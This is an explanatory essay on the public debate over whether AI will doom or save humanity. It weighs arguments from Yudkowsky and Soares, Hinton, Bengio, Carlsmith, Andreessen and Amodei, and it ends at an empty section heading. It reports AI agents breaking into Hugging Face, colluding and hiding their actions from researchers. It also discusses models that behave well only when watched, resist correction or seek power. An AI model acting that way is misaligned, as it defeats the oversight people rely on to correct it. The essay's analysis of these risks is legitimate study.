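# Will AI doom or save humanity? The public debate, and why measured accounts of AI progress are scarce in it

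## How the debate came to be about doom or salvation

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do what people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Public debate about it is mostly between two forecasts, one that machines more capable than people will escape human control and humanity will die out, and the other that such machines will end disease, poverty and dull work. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, quotes a British House of Lords committee that complained in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It also quotes the AI researcher Margaret Boden, who thought that people had hyped AI's future "since its inception".

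Three terms recur in the debate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. A system that is good at pursuing something else is misaligned, even if it is not hostile.

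Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, so that each improvement helps produce the next. The physicist Stephen Hawking described the idea in 2014 in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, saying that AI that matched or surpassed humans would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate".

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number means little without a specified outcome and date. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reported two early figures of this kind. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy gave no date for either figure, and both covered dangers other than AI, so neither can sensibly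 be compared with a current estimate for AI alone by 2040.

### Two questions, and why "measured" is not "middling"

People who argue about AI tend to conflate what it can do now and in the next few years with how it will affect humanity in the long run. Stephen Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek drew a similar distinction in *The Independent* in May 2014. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all" (quoted in Haggstrom 2014).

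The two questions need different evidence. Anyone with access to a current system can give it tasks and count the failures, but nobody can run that test on machines that do not exist yet. Answers to the long-run question therefore have to rest on argument, analogy and evidence from present systems, which is more limited than either side would like. A system's proof of a theorem does not settle whether people will control its successors, and neither does a chatbot's silly mistake.

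A measured assessment here means an account of what an AI system did, on what test, when and under what conditions, including the failures and the uncertainty. A writer can meet this standard of reporting without making a moderate forecast.

People often confuse measured views with moderate ones, but the evidence sometimes supports an extreme view. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They redid the calculation and, by Joy's account, put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. A moderate who split the difference between "certain" and "impossible" would have said 50%, which is too high by a factor of more than 100,000. Extreme predictions can also come true. In 1939 it was an extreme view that a single bomb could destroy a city, and by August 1945 one had done so.

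An extreme forecast about AI may be correct, and its extremity is not evidence for or against it. The midpoint between two forecasts is also a poor guide, because anyone can move it by making a wilder claim at one end. Cave and colleagues concede that what counts as extreme depends on one's standpoint, since experts disagree so widely about AI's potential. Someone who is unsure which of two extremes will happen is not necessarily predicting something in between. They may think that AI will probably turn out either very well or very badly, have no idea which, and give a mild outcome hardly any chance.

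### From the perceptron to the open letters

Newspapers were already voicing alarm about the computers of the British mathematician Alan Turing, in coverage collected by Oxford University Press (2018). They warned that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products" and that thinking machines would put essential workers out of a job. When a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer went on show, one verdict was "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

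In 1958 people greeted AI with wonder. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had built the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple patterns. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes its Mark I version as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images, which is close to a measured account. *The New York Times* covered the perceptron under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". In another headline, which appears in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, the newspaper promised a computer that would "Read and Grow Wiser".

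In this case at least, the exaggeration began with the inventor, whose claims were as bold as the reporters'. That summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's own magazine the coming birth of a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He also thought it possible to build conscious brains that could, in words Popular Science reprints, "reproduce themselves on an assembly line". Many critics attacked his approach.

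Around 2000 the press associated the forecast of doom with Joy and the forecast of salvation with Kurzweil. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book in which he predicted that humans would reach near immortality by merging with robotic technology. The passage in it that troubled Joy most described people drifting into such dependence on machines that they could no longer switch them off. Kurzweil had taken it from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. In *Wired* in April 2000, Joy argued for "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up certain lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

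Joy and Kurzweil did disagree about what to do, but they were fairly close on the facts. Joy wrote of the "untold promise" of the technologies he feared, and Kurzweil's "better than even" chance of survival still allowed for a large risk of doom. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, Kurzweil complained that people often paired him with Joy as the optimist against the pessimist, even though he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies. Rozek (2006), in *Future Schlock*, still called them the "Yin and Yang" of technological prediction. That pairing leaves out the computer designer Danny Hillis, whom Joy had also consulted and who thought the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

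In 2014 Hawking raised the possibility of both salvation and doom. In the May article, he and his co-authors wrote that humanity was facing "potentially the best or worst thing" in its history. They hoped for an end to war, disease and poverty. In December, answering a question about an upgrade to the equipment he used to communicate, he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and the BBC put that warning in its headline. Further down, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" and did not claim to know whether a smarter machine would help humanity, sideline it or destroy it.

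In later remarks in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, Hawking dropped the "potentially" and said powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing". He rightly acknowledged that nobody yet knew which, but he was now uncertain only about which extreme would come true.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought this debate to the general public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark heads, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. Thousands signed it, including Elon Musk (AFP, *Doomers and boosters*, eNCA, 2026). Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic,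 two of the companies building the technology. After that, it was hard to dismiss extinction as a worry for outsiders, and harder to sort people by which forecast they believed, since some of the most prominent thought both doom and salvation were possible.

### Why hope and fear arrive together

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, offer one explanation. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. Loss of control turns a hope into its matching fear. With Kate Coughlan of the BBC, they then asked 1,078 people in the UK about all eight ideas, some years before ChatGPT. Respondents who had heard of AI rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, scores of 8 to 10 count as excited and 1 to 3 as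 concerned.

| Hope | Had heard of it | Excited / concerned | Matching fear | Had heard of it | Excited / concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 25% / 21% | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% | 8% / 38% |
| Ease: computers take over everyday tasks | 53% | 29% / 13% | Obsolescence: machines replace people at work and in company | 55% | 8% / 51% |
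| Gratification: AI is the perfect friend | 16% | 11% / 30% | Alienation: people prefer AI to each other | 20% | 8% / 51% |
| Dominance: AI makes for smarter weapons | 30% | 17% / 34% | Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% / 45% |

Two of the four supposed hopes worried more people than they excited. In most pairs, similar numbers of people recognized the hope and the matching fear. Cave and colleagues take both findings as a sign that people see one underlying scenario behind each hope and its fear. That may be so, but respondents read eight separate statements in random order, and the figures would be the same if they had simply watched the same films and come away disliking AI. The wording of Obsolescence and Alienation also overlapped, which the researchers call an oversight. The scheme comes from English-language Western sources, and the researchers note that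 people in Japan and South Korea are much more receptive to the idea of AI as a friend.

Dihal has given a more ambitious explanation for why hope and fear appear together. To fulfil people's hopes, a machine would need humanlike qualities, and those same qualities would let it choose not to fulfil them. This argument assumes that a machine with the necessary abilities would also be autonomous, which fiction cannot establish. If engineers can build a system that cures diseases but has no aims of its own, the hope could be fulfilled without the danger that people fear. If they cannot, the pairing is more than a storytelling habit, and people have good reason to feel both hope and fear.

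The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) suggests that hopes for AI grow so large because people see it as a kind of master technology, one that amplifies the intelligence behind every other human achievement. Unlike a better bridge, which only helps people cross a river, better intelligence might in principle do anything, including the worst harm.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traces the pattern to early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of that writing in popular books about robots: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His main texts are by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In their version, people need saving from the body because it learns slowly, forgets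 quickly and dies. They enter the new kingdom, cyberspace, by copying their minds into machines, and the dead return as simulations. Kurzweil and Moravec expect evolution and the exponential growth of computing to guarantee this outcome, much as the ancient writers relied on God's plan.

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) offers some evidence that these ideas spread. In a survey Geraci promoted through a robotics website, 30 percent of enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind, though people who answer such a survey are not a random sample. He contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and traditional religion made it easier to welcome the machines. He admits that the comparison needs much more data.

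Resemblance does not prove descent, however, and most of the authors Geraci studies reject the God of the tradition they supposedly carry on. Geraci also writes mainly about salvation. The ancient apocalypse ends in a kingdom, and forecasts of extinction have no equivalent, so his thesis would need further work to cover the doom half of today's debate. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, tries to supply that half. In Thelot's account of the doom scenario, superintelligence is a "quasi-magical entity" that outwits humanity and then destroys it.

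None of this is evidence for or against the forecasts, and Geraci expressly leaves their accuracy aside. People still use "it's a religion" as a rebuttal, but a forecast can resemble a religious story and be accurate. Fire from the sky that consumes a city is a biblical image, for example, and it accurately describes the bombing of Hiroshima.

### The camps in September 2026

On 15 September 2026 AFP published a guide to the people in the AI debate. Its headline used the labels "doomer" and "booster", which are both often hostile. A doomer thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, while a booster expects vast benefit and wants AI built fast. The guide divides people into three groups, not two.

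AFP lists Amodei, Tegmark, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Eliezer Yudkowsky as doomers. Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The opposing group, the accelerationists, believe that technological progress is inevitable and good, and many of them profit from it. AFP names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI czar David Sacks, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. It also includes Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks their warnings are overblown. The third group, "proceeding with caution", consists of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

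This division into camps shows who is arguing with whom, but only roughly what people think will happen. Yudkowsky and Amodei are in the same camp, though Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to kill everyone and Amodei's company sells it. LeCun's doubts about the danger do not make him an accelerationist. People who care most about the harm AI already does, or who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, have no camp. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) drew on millions of news articles and social media posts and on 57 interviews with AI professionals, and found three ongoing debates: how developers make AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it. The question of whether to speed up or slow down belongs to the third debate.

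The middle group AFP describes is also an unlikely place to find measured assessments of AI. According to eNCA's text, its members are large corporations that want to avoid ending up on the wrong side of a political fight, and they talk about safety while working to keep regulation light. A company can hold this position between the two camps without telling anyone what its systems can do. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), published the same day, leaves the middle group out of its summary line, which names only Amodei, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and Huang, calling that nonsense.

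## The case that AI is likely to end humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the best-known version of this case in September 2025, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. They mean the title literally. They write, in a sentence quoted by the law and security site Lawfare, that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

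Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built with current techniques. They think nobody knows how to build one that wouldn't kill people, though they accept that one could exist. They don't say when they expect superintelligence to arrive. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), what AI will be able to do in a few years is hard to imagine, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that people will lose control by default.

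Yudkowsky and Soares are blunt partly for tactical reasons. The review in Astral Codex Ten describes their long-running dispute with "incrementalists", who share the worry but think cautious language preserves their access to government and industry. Yudkowsky and Soares think the public is tired of cautious language and might act if someone put the case plainly. According to the review, both groups believe what they say, and each also thinks its own style is better publicity.

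### Trained, not designed

To make a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers into a network and have it predict text. A program measures the error in each prediction, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In further training, the engineers reward useful answers and completed tasks. They understand the adjustment procedure very well but know much less about what the finished numbers do, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". When a spreadsheet program adds up wrongly, a programmer can find the faulty line of code, but there is no such line when a chatbot flatters its users, so the engineers train it more and check whether it has stopped.

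They argue that training therefore does not reliably give an AI the goals its engineers intended. Training rewards behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. They compare this to natural selection, which in effect trained our ancestors to pass on their genes. Our ancestors came to like sex and sugar, which helped them do so at the time, but their descendants invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that merely went along with helpfulness during training. "Pursuing" here means only that the system keeps choosing actions that lead to a particular result, whether or not it has feelings.

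Unlike natural selection, developers can watch a model misbehave and correct it, both before and after release, and this mostly works with chatbots. But Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that behaves well because someone is watching. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists among the preconditions of the argument that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Good behavior in tests would be weak evidence that such a system has good goals.

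Incidents in 2026 gave both sides real AI behaviour to argue about. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that can act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that the agents had been instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and that they also worked out how to collaborate and hid their actions from the researchers. In September, OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), from the newsletter of an Anthropic co-founder, describes a milder case in which researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the board to communicate with each other.

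People who expect the worst think these incidents confirm that training leaves systems with aims nobody intended. A sceptic can answer that the agents were trying to complete, or cheat on, tasks people set them, and that people caught them. Both readings fit the facts. The incidents are good evidence that training can go wrong and that agents will conceal things, but much weaker evidence that correction will keep failing, since OpenAI could still stop the agents and retrain the models.

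### From odd goals to conflict

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI with an odd but seemingly harmless goal would be dangerous, because money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. A system that plans well would therefore tend to gather resources and resist correction, whatever its ultimate aim. It could have reason to harm people without hating them, because they would be using things it could use and might try to stop it.

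Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar argument in the interview that Ma reports. If people asked an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, he says, a moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realize that people wanted a better world to live in and probably didn't mean that. But understanding what people meant is different from caring about it, and Hinton thinks present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have. A much smarter one, he says, would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

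The weak point in this step is the phrase "almost any goal". Perhaps most possible goals would favour seizing resources, but engineers do not choose goals at random. An agent whose goal is to book a cheap flight and then stop has little reason to seize a power station. Customers will also pay for agents that run for weeks on open-ended goals, though, so avoiding the danger this way would require companies to keep choosing narrow ones.

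Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes a "daisy chain of thought experiments" whose conclusion is already in the reviewed authors' definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit, because if intelligence means the ability to bring about whatever outcome one is after, a superintelligence defeats humanity by definition. The danger may still be real, but the dispute is then about whether anyone will build such a system, and whether a system that is superb at mathematics and programming will also be good at achieving its goals in the world.

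### Would it win?

Yudkowsky and Soares say AI would end humanity, though they cannot say how. Similarly, an amateur playing a chess program can safely predict that they will lose, but not which moves the program will make.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, treats this as the weakest part of the case. Many people in the industry accept that superintelligence will come and be powerful, and disagree only about whether its goals can be made good. The review argues that they concede too much. It says AI will solve long-standing problems, but that Yudkowsky and Soares overestimate how much AI will transform the world and underestimate how easily people can keep control of it.

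Chess does overstate the advantage of intelligence, because the two sides start with equal forces. If the program has to play without its queen, a strong human player has a good chance of winning. In a conflict with AI, humanity would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the off switches. Even a very clever scientist also has to wait a year for the result of a year-long experiment.

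But people can give up that head start. A system that already runs the factories and writes the security software would not have to seize control of them. Yoshua Bengio made a related point in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), saying that in the longer term AI "might not even need human beings anymore" to do things in the physical world. So this step depends on both how capable the systems are and how much control people have given them by then.

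No serious commentator thinks the AI systems of early 2026 could take over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. But the report came out in February, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July hid some of their actions and evaded some oversight.

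### No second try

Engineers usually learn from failure, building better bridges and aircraft after earlier ones collapsed or crashed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence, because developers can only practise on systems too weak to kill everyone. The first test of their methods on a system powerful enough to do so, they say, would risk everyone's life. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes Hinton as saying in October, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving expressed the same worry in the title of his *Time* essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), and gave about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI.

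But the Hugging Face breach was a failure that everyone survived, and developers can learn from it. If AI improves gradually, they may get many such lessons before a mistake could end humanity. The argument needs a sharp break between the systems whose failures we can survive and the one whose failure we can't. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, complains of "premises that aren't fully explained", and this one certainly needed more explaining. Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that even gradual progress must eventually produce a system that could defeat humanity, and that such a system may behave differently because it could. I suspect most informed people on the two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from weaker systems would carry over to that one.

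### Hinton and Bengio: a serious probability

Hinton and Bengio accept much of this reasoning but are less certain of its conclusion. Hinton's usual figure is 10 to 20 percent. In an interview reported by Fortune, he gave this as the chance that AI systems will "take over", called it a "wild guess", and said the true probability was very likely between 1 and 99 percent. According to the book's online supplement, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, he put his own estimate above 50 percent in 2024. He quotes the lower figure to allow for colleagues who think the risk is smaller.

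On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, the presenter asked Hinton about a departing Anthropic researcher's claim that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), Hinton thought 10 percent was not unreasonable and 1 percent was silly, but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it. He had once expected the danger to arrive in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might arrive in ten or less. A month later, Constantin gave Hinton's figure as 10 to 20 percent for the end of humanity "in the coming decades".

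Hinton's estimate has hardly changed, but what it refers to has. He has used it for the chance of an AI takeover, which some people might survive, and for the chance of extinction. The period it covers has also varied, from several decades to perhaps only one, and a 10 percent risk over ten years is far more urgent than the same risk over fifty. A chart of his p(doom) would not show that he has changed his mind.

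Bengio has no current figure for the probability of doom. The last one he stated, according to the prediction-market page *P(Doom)*, was 20 percent, in an earlier interview. In October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, as quoted in Futurism's *Final Destination*. By January 2026 he was more hopeful. He told Goldman (2026) that his new research had shifted his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". The design he explained to 80,000 Hours centers on a "predictor" that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Later in 2026 *Fortune* republished the October interview, and The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reported it as a renewed warning, so some readers will have seen the October remarks after his more hopeful ones.

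In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and the future "uncertain and debated", but was confident that people can create AI that remains under their control. A week earlier he had told AFP that the destruction of humanity was "one extreme" among the possible outcomes. By 24 November, CBS News had run the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. These statements are consistent with one another, but they are far from the view, put forward in one book, that nobody knows how to keep AI under human control.

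The less certain version of the argument, that AI might end humanity, is harder to refute. Hinton compares the situation to a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, which nobody would board. On this view, each step of the argument needs only a non-negligible chance of being true, so a critic has to do more than show that a step is doubtful. But the comparison takes the 10 percent for granted. A bus company can estimate the risk of a crash from its accident record, while there is no such record for superintelligence because humanity has never built one.

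Jensen Huang of Nvidia said Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science", and he called such predictions irresponsible in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Hinton more or less agrees with the first complaint, since he has called the number a guess himself. But if nobody can calculate the risk, no calculation can show that it is close to zero.

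### Six probabilities multiplied

Some people avoid numbers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Readers could take "meaningful risk" to mean 2 percent or 40 percent.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith preferred numbers for this reason. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (revised 2022), he divided the argument into six steps, estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities together.

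| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
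| This grows until all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first estimated a probability of about 5 percent that humanity would permanently lose power to AI by 2070, and later raised it to more than 10 percent. Extinction would count as such a loss, but so would outcomes in which people survive, so the estimate does not quite address the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

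The product is very sensitive to the inputs. Someone who gives every step 90 percent gets 53 percent (0.9 to the sixth power), which makes catastrophe more likely than not. Someone who gives every step 30 percent gets 0.07 percent. A threefold difference at each step becomes a 729-fold difference in the result. Two sensible people might not bother to argue over 80 percent versus 60 percent at each step, but those estimates give 26 percent and 5 percent. Doubling only Carlsmith's two 40 percent estimates raises his result from 5 percent to 21 percent, roughly the top of Hinton's range.

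It is very hard to reach near-certainty by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. Axios gives the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99 percent, which would require an average of more than 99.998 percent at each step. People with figures like that usually take disaster as the default and think a long list of things must go right to avoid it, rather than multiplying the probabilities of steps toward it.

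This is close to an objection that Carlsmith discusses. People are generally reluctant to call anything 98 percent likely, so adding steps to an argument tends to lower the product. Six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent. If each step is split in two and every half is also rated at 90 percent, the result is 28 percent. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, assumed even odds at each, and got 2 percent. Yudkowsky uses that forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A 2 percent event can happen, but the hurdles were not independent, since a candidate who clears three of them is probably stronger than he looked and so more likely to clear the rest.

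Carlsmith replies that he tried to keep his probabilities consistent with one another and with broader considerations, and that explicit numbers help people see where they disagree. He also concedes that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, which makes the product a lower bound. The reply is reasonable, but it defends his care in choosing the numbers more than his method. Someone could use the same method to make humanity's survival look unlikely by splitting it into twelve steps.

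Bengio's own breakdown avoids part of the problem. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he asks readers to estimate the probabilities that sufficiently powerful AI arrives, that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and that existing defences hold. Either the deliberate or the accidental route is enough. If every probability is 50 percent and the two routes are independent, the risk is about 19 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the accidental route alone.

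### Whether anyone can test it

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make an academic version of Huang's complaint about science in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the peer-reviewed literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 publications, and removed duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject. At least two of the three read each remaining paper, and 81 made the final sample.

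Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support. Many authors tied the danger to machine consciousness or self-awareness and assumed that machines would acquire it. Calculations of dates and probabilities were very common, and Bareis and colleagues think they make guesswork look precise. Leonard Dung, for example, argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini speculated that one kind of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Almost nobody discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that forecasts of runaway self-improvement leave out physical limits and the falling productivity of research.

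Only some of this criticism applies to Yudkowsky and Soares. Their argument requires a machine to be effective at getting results, but not to be conscious. Shortages of chips or electricity would affect when superintelligence arrives more than what it does afterwards. The sample also leaves out much of the debate. Bareis and colleagues note that books, blogs and commentaries dominate the debate, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out a year after their search. In a summary on the website of Human-IST, an institute at the University of Fribourg, they add that critics of the extinction argument seem to publish outside the two databases, so the 81 papers are not a fair sample of the critics either.

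Their most serious charge is that these futures "can neither be proven or disproven". That is true of the last steps, at least in advance, but researchers can test the earlier ones. They can check whether training produces the goals they intended, whether models hide what they do, and whether a correction lasts, and by 2026 they also had real incidents to study. They can't yet establish what good behaviour shows about a model's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares can count misbehaviour as evidence for their view and say that a well-behaved model may be concealing its goals. Nothing would then count as evidence against their view unless researchers learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

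## The case that AI will greatly benefit humanity

The hopeful case starts from what human intelligence has already done. Marc Andreessen, whom AFP describes as an accelerationist, made this case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He writes that smarter people do better at almost everything social scientists measure, including school, work, health and lifespan. He also credits intelligence with giving humanity science, medicine and art, and says that without it "we would all still be living in mud huts". Because AI adds to the supply of intelligence, Andreessen expects it to improve whatever intelligence improves, and he calls developing it a "moral obligation".

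He estimates that intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. That can't be true of income. American output per person is about $75,000 a year, and nobody could have lived on a ten-thousandth of that, or $7.50 a year. A hundredfold rise would be more plausible and would support his argument just as well.

The bigger difficulty is that intelligence helps the people who have it because they use it for their own ends. Whether a machine's intelligence helps people depends on what the machine does with it. Andreessen replies that AI is code that people own and control, that it has no goals of its own, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system doesn't have to be alive to keep choosing actions that lead to a result its makers never wanted, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The toaster comparison also fits poorly with Andreessen's own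 expectation that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world".

Andreessen's argument from past panics is stronger. Electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics, and people have predicted mass unemployment since the mechanical loom. He concedes that some technologies did harm and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of ruin, but it is a poor guide to the risk of human extinction, because no one would be left to record one.

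He gives the standard economic argument on jobs and inequality. Machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire the workers the machines replaced. The owners of AI will sell it to everyone because that makes them the most money, which is roughly what happened with phones. The argument is less convincing if AI can also do the new jobs, because someone with no wage can't buy much even at very low prices.

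### A century of biology in ten years

Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a more careful, quantified case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes what could happen "if everything goes right" in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI, which he also calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

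Amodei doesn't think this country would transform the world overnight, because other things limit what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Physicists who lack data from particle accelerators can't settle which theory is right by thinking harder. Nobody can break the laws of physics, and chaotic systems are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. People are also slow to change their habits and their laws, including those on clinical trials.

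He still expects enormous gains in biology, where he used to work. He estimates that scientists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talent would produce them at least ten times as fast, because a small number of researchers make many of them and some are made years later than they could have been. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. He concludes that powerful AI could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, though he is very skeptical that it could make a century's worth in one year.

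An obvious objection is that thinking is only part of the work. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six for research and four for trials. An AI that finished the research instantly would make the process only two and a half times faster. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit, whereas regulators approved the very effective COVID vaccines in nine months. He adds that AI could develop many drugs at once, so even if each took four years, they would arrive together.

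These answers are good for vaccines but weaker for aging, since the direct way to test whether a drug helps people live to 150 is to wait and see whether they do. Amodei acknowledges this and says researchers would need reliable early signs of aging to measure instead.

Some of his extrapolations are also generous. He thinks AI could cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and notes that death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that rate they would fall 87 percent in a century, and a 95 percent cut would take nearly 150 years. He calls a doubling of the human lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but he admits that this was mostly because fewer children died.

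Amodei is less sure that the benefits would reach poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions can block them. He guesses that perhaps half of the health gains would reach the poorest within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for developing economies is growth of 20 percent a year, which would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favor peace or democracy.

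### Altman's gentle takeoff

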